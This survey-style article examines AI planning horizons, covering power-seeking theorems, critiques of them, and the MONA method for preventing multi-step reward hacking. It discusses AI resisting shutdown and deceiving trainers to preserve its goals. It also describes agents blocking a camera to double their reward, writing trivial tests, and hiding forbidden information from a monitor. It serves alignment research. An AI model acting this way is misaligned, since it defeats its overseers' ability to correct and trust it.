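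A long horizon is only one of his conditions. The AI also has to make plans and carry them out, consider seizing power as an option, and find that option better than the alternatives. He compares the AI to an employee who has a 50% chance of success if she tries to steal $10 million from her company. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job. If she cared only about this week, money that she couldn't safely spend for a year would not tempt her.

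Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI systems with unlimited horizons, and thinks many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. But some tasks need a longer horizon, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. A system could also acquire a long horizon by accident, for example if it learned a rule against causing harm and applied it to harm in the distant future.

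### Power as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into theorems about MDPs. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their model, a goal is a reward function, which assigns a reward to each state. To measure the agent's power in a state s, they work out how well it could do from there under each of many reward functions, and take the average:

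POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s, so its choices can't change that reward. The factor (1−γ)/γ converts the remaining total into an average reward per step, which keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

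For example, suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a state it can never leave, such as being switched off. The right path leads to a junction, where it has to move to one of three other states it can never leave. The rewards of the junction and the four inescapable states are independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

On the left, the agent gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average. At the junction, it can pick the best of three rewards, which is 3/4 on average. These averages are the POWER of the two states, and they don't depend on γ.

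The horizon does affect how often the agent should go right. Let L be the reward on the left, J the reward at the junction, and M the highest of the three rewards beyond it. After multiplying both discounted totals by (1−γ), going left is worth L and going right is worth

(1−γ)J + γM

When γ is close to 0, the agent compares L with J. Each is equally likely to be higher, so going right is better for half of all reward functions. When γ is close to 1, the agent compares L with M, and going right is better unless L is the highest of the four permanent rewards, so it is better for three quarters of reward functions. In between, this share is 1/2 + γ/4. The table shows the share for different numbers of permanent states beyond the junction.

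| Permanent states beyond the junction | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 52.5% | 62.5% | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| 9 | 54% | 70% | 86% | 89.6% |
| 99 | 54.9% | 74.5% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

Extra options barely matter to a short-sighted agent. At γ = 0.1 the share never exceeds 55%, no matter how many states lie beyond the junction.

Turner and colleagues proved more general results, without assuming independent rewards, by swapping rewards between states. Suppose the left path also had an entrance room before its permanent state. If a reward function makes going left better, then exchanging the rewards of the two left-hand states with those of the junction and one of the states beyond it makes going right better. Each assignment of rewards that favours the left can therefore be paired with one that favours the right, so going left is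 better for at most half of the assignments.

This argument works for every γ, but only if the futures on one side include an exact copy of the futures on the other, which is rare. The second main theorem needs less symmetry. It covers an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an infinite horizon, so only the states or cycles where it finally settles matter. A shut-down agent can settle in just one state, while an agent that keeps running can usually choose among many. Avoiding shutdown is therefore better under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, turning into a ghost ends the game, while the other directions leave thousands of final states or cycles within reach. Staying alive is better under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

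The theorem about shutdown thus applies to an agent with the longest possible horizon. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Leading to more POWER doesn't always make an action better. In one of their environments, the action that leads to more POWER (3/4 versus 2/3) is best for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

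### Temporary and permanent losses

A longer horizon makes reversible setbacks matter less to an agent. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1−γ. An agent that starts in the worse state can spend one step moving to the better one, and then has the same options. That step accounts for half of the weight on future rewards when γ is 0.5, but only 1% when γ is 0.99.

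If recovering from a loss takes k steps, the same reasoning gives a limit of 1−γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.1 when recovery takes ten steps and 0.99 when it takes 500. With γ = 0.999, the limit for 500 steps falls to 0.39. So whether a loss is practically permanent depends on how long recovery takes relative to the agent's horizon.

At the fork, where neither choice can be reversed, the difference in POWER is 1/4 for every γ. By this measure, an agent with a very long horizon loses almost nothing if someone switches it off and is certain to switch it on again an hour later. If the agent isn't sure of being restarted, it risks a permanent loss, and the limit no longer holds.

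The same concern for permanent losses can make an agent careful. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase would permanently remove options, so most reward functions favour leaving it intact, at least at first.

### Do the theorems predict what an AI will do?

The theorems describe optimal agents that can see the full state of a finite environment. Turner and colleagues stress that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also note that their definition oddly gives anyone buying a lottery ticket the power to win, because one of the available choices is the winning ticket, even though the buyer doesn't know which.

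In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to what people infer from the theorems. He writes that more money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even if power would be useful to an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone that it will pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control, as the argument for catastrophe requires.

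Thorstad also distinguishes avoiding shutdown from disempowering humanity. In Turner's sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, which might be saving the whales or drinking green tea. Keeping options open might even be a reason to leave people alone. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

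A defender can reply that people would stop a system that turned out to have bad goals by shutting it down, so a tendency to resist shutdown is dangerous even in an agent that isn't trying to take over the world. Thorstad accepts that resistance to shutdown is an important part of the wider argument, but he objects that it doesn't show where the bad goals would come from.

Thorstad also asks what would happen if engineers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Suppose the left path at the fork led to a choice of nine permanent dreams, while the right path still led to three permanent states. With independent rewards and γ close to 1, going left would be better for three quarters of all reward functions. Either most far-sighted agents would choose to dream, in which case the danger has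 an easy fix, or they would see that all the dreams are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what they do.

The second answer seems right. An agent with goals for the outside world would value all the dreams about equally, because none of them affects that world. It would still value its freedom to act, because it could use that freedom to achieve those goals. This keeps the intuition behind the theorem but requires an assumption about the agent's goals, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need few such assumptions.

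Thorstad's last objection is that being able to swap an agent's rewards doesn't show that the agent could easily have had the swapped values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Exchanging the two numbers gives the values of a mugger, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Each additional crime he could commit adds more swaps that favour crime, but thinking of more crimes doesn't make him more likely to turn criminal. Similarly, training doesn't assign rewards at random. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They agree that designers try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their model doesn't include training, so it can't show how hard this is.

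Thorstad argues that modern systems understand what people want, and as evidence he describes asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence about how a system would behave during a long task, particularly since Thorstad notes that a system with harmful goals would have reason to hide them.

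Thorstad's three objections target the original theorems. He expects many of his points to apply to later results built on the same model, but he doesn't argue this case by case. He also presents the shutdown result as if it held for every γ. Turner and colleagues derived it for average reward, but Thorstad leaves out that step to keep the mathematics simple. The omission doesn't weaken his objections, but it hides how much the result depends on a long horizon.

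Carlsmith, whose earlier work is one of Thorstad's main targets, concedes that he had left instrumental convergence too vague, and that a system's having *some* incentive to seek power settles very little. But he adds that the incentive need not be strong if taking over would be easy. A system that was almost certain to succeed would have no reason to fear failure. If it also had many routes to power, it could probably find one that didn't involve anything it was unwilling to do. It would then take over if it preferred the result even slightly to the best alternative.

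This answers part of the bank example. Thorstad's scruples about robbery wouldn't stop him from taking the bank's money if he found a way to get it that he didn't consider wrong. They would stop him if he objected to having other people's money at all, and an AI might similarly object to ruling over people. Carlsmith himself thinks it unclear whether even superintelligent agents would have a sufficient incentive to seek power by default.

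### Would a long-term planner beat people with short-term tools?

An agent with good reasons to seek power may still fail to get it. In the GPT-3-era essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman argued that AI systems with long-term goals would have little advantage over people who use AI systems with short-term goals.

They call a goal short-term if others can judge the product on its own merits, as with a bridge design or software that has to pass certain tests. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over the next decade, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has played out. They argue that humans would lose control only if AI systems with long-term goals were far more powerful, in several important fields, than any with short-term goals. Otherwise people could use the short-term systems to defend themselves, for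 instance by writing software that is provably secure against hacking.

Barak and Edelman doubt this mainly because the world is hard to predict. Sophisticated weather models forecast the next few days much better than simple ones, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, and eventually disappears. If business and politics are similar, extra intelligence helps an engineer more than a chief executive. Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and the heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, although the company heads earned three times as much.

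Barak and Edelman also expected long-term goals to be difficult to train. If each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent will reach a reward 100 steps away in only 0.6% of its attempts, so it will rarely get a reward to learn from. Developers would therefore train systems on short objectives, and Barak and Edelman saw no reason why such training should consistently produce long-term goals. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict one word at a time. It could have made its later predictions easier by writing "blah" ten times, after which the next word would almost certainly be "blah" again. It didn't, because its training scored each prediction separately.

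The Swedish figures are weak evidence. Companies choose leaders for their experience and other abilities as well as their test scores, so the figures don't show how much a more intelligent leader would achieve. The claim that reinforcement learning has had little success outside games and other simple settings is out of date, since developers now routinely use it to train language models.

One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that they would have to rule out every long-term strategy with a large advantage, because an AI would need to find only one. Another pointed out that science also depends on long-term plans. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof.

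More fundamentally, an agent doesn't need to predict the distant future to benefit from power. Resources that suit many purposes become more useful as the future becomes more uncertain. Suppose the agent at the fork doesn't know any of the rewards yet, but will learn them when it reaches the junction. Going left is then worth 1/2 per step on average, and going right is worth 1/2 + γ/4. The agent should go right for any γ above 0, and it gains more by going right the longer its horizon is. Unpredictability is a reason to avoid elaborate schemes, but it is also a reason to save money and keep options open.

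Training might also produce long-term goals unintentionally. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code and penalises it whenever a check finds that it has tampered with the logs. Some tampering comes to light only a month later, so the company starts penalising that as well. This could produce an AI that doesn't tamper, or one that tampers only in ways nobody will discover within a month. The second AI would need goals that extend a month ahead, although the company only wanted working code. Barak and Edelman accept that training on short tasks could produce long-term goals by accident, but they expect preventing this to be easier than giving a deliberately long-term system the right goals.

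Barak and Edelman's defence also assumes that people can rely on their short-term systems. If those systems have learned to look good to whoever is checking them, people who use them to monitor a more ambitious AI may be falsely reassured. How often this would happen is an empirical question that the argument about forecasting doesn't help answer.

### A proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

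Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*), argue that highly capable agents that plan over the long term have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not reinforcement learning produced them. They think tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent, so the usual testing before release wouldn't work. Their main proposal is to ban developers from building long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability. Governments would also strictly control the resources needed to build them. The abstract mentions mandatory reporting as well.

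*Position* (2025), a paper on how to regulate AI agents, cites the proposal among recent work on existential risk but proposes a different criterion, the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously. An inspector could record these actions directly but would find it harder to observe how far ahead the agent plans.

A rule against long-term planners would also need to specify whether it limits how far ahead an agent looks or how far into the future it cares about outcomes. An AI that writes a five-year business plan has to look five years ahead, but it may care only about finishing the document today. The incentives that worry Cohen and colleagues come from caring about later outcomes, so a limit on lookahead would ban some harmless forecasting tools. It might also miss an agent that cares about the distant future but gathers resources whenever it can without planning far ahead.

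Thorstad argues that policies based on existential risk need stronger support than the existing arguments about power-seeking provide. The case for restricting long-term planners also depends on what people would give up. If Barak and Edelman are right that most of the value of AI will come from short-term systems, people would lose little from a ban on long-term planners, and developers would have little reason to evade it. If long-term planners turn out to be much better at running companies or research programmes, people would lose much more, and a developer who broke the ban would gain a large advantage over those who complied.

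## Does shortening an agent's horizon make it safer?

An agent that cares only about the near future has little reason to acquire power that it could use only later. Some researchers have therefore proposed making AI systems *myopic*, so that they choose actions based only on the results of the current step or the next few. A designer can limit how far ahead the agent counts rewards when it chooses an action, or how many later rewards are credited to an action during training.

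### An agent that acts for ever but plans N steps ahead

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that never stops acting but plans only N steps ahead. At each step, it uses what it has learned to build a model of the world that ends after N steps. It then finds the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ Rₜ, summed over the next N steps only

and takes that policy's first action in the real world before starting again. Holtman calls this *counterfactual* planning because the designer makes the model wrong on purpose, since the real world doesn't end after N steps. The result is a moving window, used here as a safety measure.

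Holtman lists three benefits of a short horizon. The agent never makes an investment that pays off only after more than N steps, so its overseers have fewer possible plans to worry about. Mistakes in the reward function about the distant future do no immediate harm, because the agent doesn't look that far ahead. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

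The first benefit is limited, because an agent with a short horizon can still become powerful if each stage returns more than it takes within that horizon. Suppose an agent earns 1 a step and plans over 15 steps, including the present one. It can invest 1 a step for ten steps, after which its earnings double. Within its horizon it would invest 10 and gain only 5, so it declines. Now suppose that each investment instead raises its earnings by 0.1 from the next step on. Each investment of 1 then returns 1.4 within the horizon, so the agent makes all ten and ends up with the same doubled earnings.

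*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, which proposes a different kind of myopic agent, objects that nobody knows how to choose N. If N is too low, the agent won't be capable enough to compete with other systems, and if N is too high, the agent may have reason to deceive people. The right value depends on how much the agent can do in a step. A limit of one hour might be safe for a slow system and dangerous for one that can break into thousands of computers in that time.

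### Getting the foresight from an overseer

An agent that counts only the present step's reward would never take an action whose benefit comes later, such as planting a tree, so by itself it is no use for most work. The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents one step at a time and letting an overseer supply the foresight.

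MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer did not want, through at least two steps that work only together. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice the problem, which fails if they can't detect it. MONA is meant to remove the agent's incentive to set up such a hack, whether or not anyone could detect it. Jiang and colleagues studied short planning horizons as a way to limit the damage from errors in an agent's model of the world, whereas Holtman's agent and MONA are meant to limit the damage from errors in the agent's reward.

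Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in state s to pick the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. MONA trains it to pick the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A(s, a), the *approval*, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

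The two formulas agree if the approval equals the expected total of later rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent with ideal approval acts optimally. They also prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next state onwards, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. The safety must therefore come from the source of the approval. Ordinary training estimates later rewards from those the agent collected, including any it got by cheating, whereas an overseer who judges an action in advance approves only of what looks useful to a person.

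The difference in incentives can be stated as a theorem. An agent has an *incentive to control* something if it could achieve more by controlling that thing directly. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the state that immediately results, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from then on.

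The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control X exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action, through X, to something it is trying to maximise. In ordinary training, the action affects the next state, which affects the one after, and so on to every later reward. A MONA agent isn't trying to maximise later rewards when it chooses an action, so the paths to those rewards give it no incentive to control the states along them. But it is trying to maximise the overseer's approval, so it still has an incentive to fool the overseer.

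### The camera and the two boxes

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated four-by-four grid with an agent, two boxes, and a hole in the bottom left corner. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera points along the bottom row, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in.

The agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step, with a limit of 50 steps. It can earn more by pushing a box in front of the camera and then getting both boxes into the hole. For example, if the intended solution takes 10 steps, it earns 0.90, and if the hack takes 25, it earns 1.75. The researchers also defined an ideal reward, which the agent never saw. It gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box.

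They simulated an overseer by calculating the best policy under the ideal reward and using each state's value under that policy as the approval. To simulate a worse overseer, they added random noise to these values. They then varied the optimisation horizon from 1 step (MONA) to all 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning) and recorded whether the agent failed the task, pushed in one box as intended, or blocked the camera and hacked the reward.

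With perfect approval, the MONA agent did what the designer wanted, and hacking became more common as the optimisation horizon grew. When approval was noisy, agents with short horizons were more likely to fail. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good results without any hacking.

Noise probably matters so much with a one-step horizon because a move towards the goal and a wasted move differ in value by only about 0.02, so a little noise can hide which is better. Over a longer horizon, the agent can also count the reward of 1 for getting a box into the hole. An agent with no approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

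In a version with four boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the optimisation horizon could be before hacking appeared. A designer can take reassurance from this only if they know how complicated the easiest hack is. They usually won't, so they would have to choose a horizon well below their best guess at the longest safe one.

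The researchers calculated these agents' behaviour exactly and also trained neural networks on the same task by trial and error. On average over ten trials, ordinary training led to hacking, while MONA led to the intended behaviour. When they started MONA from a network that always hacked, the network unlearned the hack, so MONA doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering it.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reproduced part of this work and tried a more realistic overseer. Heath replaced perfect approval with two simple learned models, one predicting the probability that the agent was doing the task as intended and the other the probability that it was hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

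| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | not reported |

The first two rows come from data that Google DeepMind released, so they confirm the original findings but don't independently replicate them. The last row comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result shows that a poor overseer can make an agent useless, but it doesn't show whether a longer run would have made the agent competent or taught it to cheat.

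Farquhar and colleagues also tested language models on tasks with two steps. In one, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. In a task about loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to pass on forbidden information in a form that a monitor missed, but MONA did not.

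### Why the approval must not depend on results

A short-horizon agent can still learn a hack if its overseer sees how each action turns out before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in which a second model, which had stopped learning, finished the task after each action, and its score served as the approval. The agent in training no longer had a future self to cooperate with, but it learned to steer the second model into completing the hack.

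If the approval depends on what happens later, the theorem's diagram has arrows from later states to the approval. Because the agent is trying to maximise the approval, it again has an incentive to control those states. In the extreme case, the overseer plays out the whole episode, adds up the rewards and uses the total as the approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options short of this. The most cautious is to approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally, which rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. They expect it will often be better to ask how useful the action looks if the agent carries on from there, since people can judge many plans they couldn't execute.

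They also consider asking a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but warn that this can bring the problem back even if no one looks at the results. In the camera task, traders betting on the agent's reward might foresee that it will block the camera and collect the reward twice, so they would bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the move without knowing why it was valuable.

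### Can short-sighted training produce a far-sighted agent?

*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes *myopic training*, which judges an AI system over one short period at a time, from *myopic cognition*, in which the system itself cares only about the short term, and warns that the first doesn't guarantee the second. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. They say that MONA removes one incentive for multi-step hacks, but that a model might still pursue them for other reasons, such as a character its developers gave it. They cite Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic training partly because a system may learn to optimise for its own goals while it runs.

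Long-term goals could arise in several ways. Suppose a company trains an AI to answer customers' emails and scores it each evening only on that day's work.

A language model that has learned to continue human writing might imitate people who have long-term plans. For example, it can play a company founder with a ten-year plan, and it may pursue that plan for as long as it stays in the role.

An agent scored on each day's work might also learn "keep customers happy" instead of "keep customers happy until midnight", because a goal with no deadline is simpler. If no day's work affects the next day's score, the two goals earn the same score, so training doesn't favor the one with the deadline.

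Developers might select for foresight without meaning to. Suppose they train 100 copies of an AI and every few weeks replace the worst ones with duplicates of the best. A copy that spends today making tomorrow's work easier scores slightly lower today but does better over several weeks, so more copies of it survive. This possibility has some experimental support. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* cites work by Krueger and colleagues, who found that giving no weight to later rewards doesn't always remove the incentive to act for the future.

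The overseer's approval can itself teach an agent to think ahead. If the overseer rewards replies that will keep customers loyal for years, the agent can score well by learning to forecast loyalty and choosing whatever increases it. It might also learn that money and influence help, because the overseer can see that they do. Under MONA, the overseer judges each action separately and can reject a grab for power even if it would work. But a designer can also penalise such grabs under ordinary training, so MONA's advantage depends on whether people judge proposed actions more reliably than they write reward functions.

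A more worrying possibility is that the AI deceives its trainers. Suppose it has learned a slightly wrong goal, such as getting customers to stop writing. If it cares only about today, it pursues that goal openly and gets a low score. If it also cares about next year, it has a reason to do good work now, so that training doesn't change its goal before it can act on it. The far-sighted version scores higher today, so even daily training might favour it. Training could instead correct the goal, and nobody has shown whether that would be easier than making the AI far-sighted.

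Finally, an agent that cares only about the present might still act for the future because of how it reasons about its copies in other episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 now and takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. A short-sighted agent should press it. But if the agent believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does, it expects to end up with −9 if it presses, because its predecessor would have pressed too, and with 0 if it refrains. It may therefore refrain, although its choice can't change what the predecessor did.

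Uncertainty can have the same effect. If pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that doesn't know which step it is at should not press it if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. An AI that can't tell whether it is still in training might behave well for a similar reason.

Some of these routes are more plausible than others. An agent that passes up the reward of 1 it would get for pressing the button earns less in that episode, so training on single episodes should weaken the habit. One reader of the post makes this argument about current methods. A goal without a deadline doesn't reduce an agent's reward in training, and deception increases it, so a one-step objective discourages neither.

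*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests changing how the agent reasons instead of relying on its rewards. The proposed agent chooses as if its actions had no effect on the decisions of any other agent, including its own future self. It therefore sees no point in deceiving anyone, but it also sees no point in asking someone to open a door. The hope is that such an agent could still be useful for simulating other systems, such as people who give good advice. The proposal also depends on the agent correctly recognising which parts of the world are agents. An agent that modelled a person as a collection of mechanical parts could be willing to deceive them.

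### How much can go wrong in one step?

MONA doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. An assistant can also flatter its user within a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually detect such tricks more easily than long schemes, and that MONA should be combined with better ways of judging single actions.

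The designer also has to make each step small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. For an agent that only edits text, a step might be a whole document. For a system much more capable than people, the largest safe step might be very small, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that its size is uncertain.

An agent can also fool its overseer in a single step. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses an AI that plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it and approve the novel, but without reading it, the overseer can't predict how the novel will affect its readers. The overseer could approve only plans whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain, but that would make the AI less useful.

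### What do people give up?

A MONA agent won't learn strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, whether they are harmful or brilliant. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made that move difficult or impossible to learn, since no human overseer would have approved it in advance.

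This loss matters most where the reward is right. Winning at Go is easy to define, so a surprising way to win is welcome. The programming task had a flawed reward, and the MONA model was better at the job. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and suggested closer monitoring first. However, they warned that developers who use a monitor's findings as a training signal may teach the agent to evade the monitor. They compared this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

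### Is a shorter horizon always less harmful?

Shortening an agent's horizon does not always reduce the harm it does, because a short-sighted agent has no reason to preserve what others will need later. For example, an agent managing a lake might be able to catch either all 100 tonnes of fish now or 10 tonnes a year forever. If it counts more than ten years of catches, it keeps the fish alive, but if it counts only three, it empties the lake. If it counts only the next minute, it may not fish at all, because it couldn't catch anything in that time.

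In this example, agents with intermediate horizons cause the damage. The agent's goal is harmless, so a long horizon makes it careful. A long horizon would give an agent with a bad goal more reason to seek power. Someone who shortens a system's horizon because they distrust its goals may therefore make it more wasteful before they make it safe. If the system can do more in a minute, they have to shorten its horizon further to make it safe.

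An agent with a longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce these totals. The agent that looks one step ahead picks the better path by luck, because it ignores the later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent could also stumble on a reward hack that takes many steps if its first moves happened to earn high rewards immediately, though they consider this much less dangerous than training an agent to search for one.

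### How much useful work needs a long horizon?

In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that people could get a lot of valuable work from systems with short horizons. He is thinking mainly of AI safety research. The systems could write papers, find bugs in code, run brief experiments and test security, and people could judge the results fairly quickly. People, rather than the systems, would consider distant side effects, such as whether a proposal would poison the drinking water in a hundred years.

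He extends the argument to long projects. Suppose someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how, asks an AI for a plan and then for each next step as events unfold. The AI cares only about the reward for its latest suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the person can recognise good suggestions, even if they couldn't come up with them, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to make suggestions that work. The plan then covers a year, even though the AI's own goal extends only to the reward for its latest suggestion.

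This depends on people being able to check the suggestions. If the AI can win approval for plans that merely look good, people get plans that fail. Carlsmith notes that these are still different from plans designed to help the AI take over.

Carlsmith accepts other reasons for doubt. Some tasks that matter for safety may be too hard for people to check at all, and developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to keep them short-term. He shares the worry that someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. A system that needs a person's approval at each step may also be less competitive than one that pursues a distant goal directly. He thinks people may well train long-term systems anyway, because they want results such as the highest possible profit a year from now.

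## How can a planning horizon be inferred from behaviour?

A designer can set a program's discount factor, but an observer has to infer a person's or an animal's from its behaviour or, with people, ask. Choices between sooner and later rewards mainly reflect an agent's goal horizon, while models fitted to how it plays games mainly estimate its lookahead depth. Survey answers seem to mix the two.

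### Sooner or later?

The simplest method is to offer an agent a small reward now or a larger one later, and adjust the small one until the agent doesn't mind which it gets. Suppose it is indifferent between 80 now and 100 in ten steps. If it discounts exponentially and values every unit equally, then

80 = 100γ¹⁰

so γ = 0.8^(1/10), or about 0.978, and the effective horizon is about 45 steps.

An experimenter usually sees only the agent's choices, which narrow its effective horizon to a range. If the agent turns down 70 now to wait for the 100, but takes 85 now, its effective horizon is between 29 and 62 steps. A small change in the indifference point changes the estimate a lot. An agent that is indifferent at 90 instead of 80 has an effective horizon of about 95 steps, more than twice as long.

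The estimate also depends on how the agent values different amounts. If it values an amount of money at its square root, then 80 is worth 89% as much as 100, and the same answer implies an effective horizon of 90 steps. One answer also can't distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.025 is also indifferent between 80 now and 100 in ten steps, but it would accept 44 now in place of 100 in fifty steps, while the exponential discounter would accept 33. The experimenter therefore has to ask about at least two delays.

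Even then, the results may not carry over to other dates. Jang and Urminsky, in *Cross-Period Impatience*, report that people reliably make inconsistent choices over time only when the dates involved are much further away, such as months into the future. They attribute this to the financial periods into which people divide time, a pattern which extra impatience about the present can't explain.

A more basic problem is that an agent can refuse to wait for reasons other than impatience. Suppose it chooses a reward of 10 now over 50 in five steps. An observer who assumes exponential discounting would conclude that its discount factor γ is below 0.725 and its effective horizon is less than four steps. But a perfectly patient agent would make the same choice if it thought it had less than a 20% chance of getting the 50. So would a patient agent that trusted the offer but looked only four steps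 ahead, because it would not see the 50.

### Working out the goal and the horizon together

In these experiments, the experimenter knows the rewards. In other settings, an observer may see what an agent does without knowing what it wants. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates an agent's reward function from its behaviour, and the observer often has to assume a discount factor first.

A planning horizon is hard to infer from behaviour because the same action can fit either a long horizon or a short one. A woman who plants a walnut tree may want shade for her grandchildren in sixty years, or she may enjoy planting trees and not care what happens after that afternoon.

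Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a general version of this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They consider an agent that usually picks the better action but sometimes picks a worse one, with probabilities that depend on how much the actions differ in value. Even if an observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state, and what each action leads to, any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1 can produce exactly this behaviour when paired with some reward function.

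In this model the discount factor can be 0, so any behaviour of a far-sighted agent could also come from an agent that cares only about the present step and likes those actions. Watching an agent in a single environment therefore cannot prove that it cares about the future.

The observer can't find the reward function even if they know the discount factor, γ. With ten states and two actions, there are twenty unknown rewards. The agent's behaviour provides only ten independent numbers, because the probabilities of the two actions in each state add up to 1.

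Suppose an agent at a fork turns right 90% of the time and has no further choices. If the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value, turning right must be worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than turning left. But an observer can't tell when the agent receives the extra reward. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 might get 2.2 immediately for turning right, while one with γ = 0.5 might get 4.4 at the next step, and one with γ = 0.9 might get 2.44 at the next step.

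Watching the agent in a second environment can help. For example, the observer could lengthen the path to the right, so that any later reward takes longer to arrive.

| Possible explanation | Right turns, original path | One step longer | Ten steps longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0, reward for the turn itself | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| γ = 0.5, reward at the next step | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| γ = 0.9, reward at the next step | 90% | 88% | 68% |

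One extra step barely distinguishes the agent that ignores the future from the most patient one. Ten extra steps separate all three.

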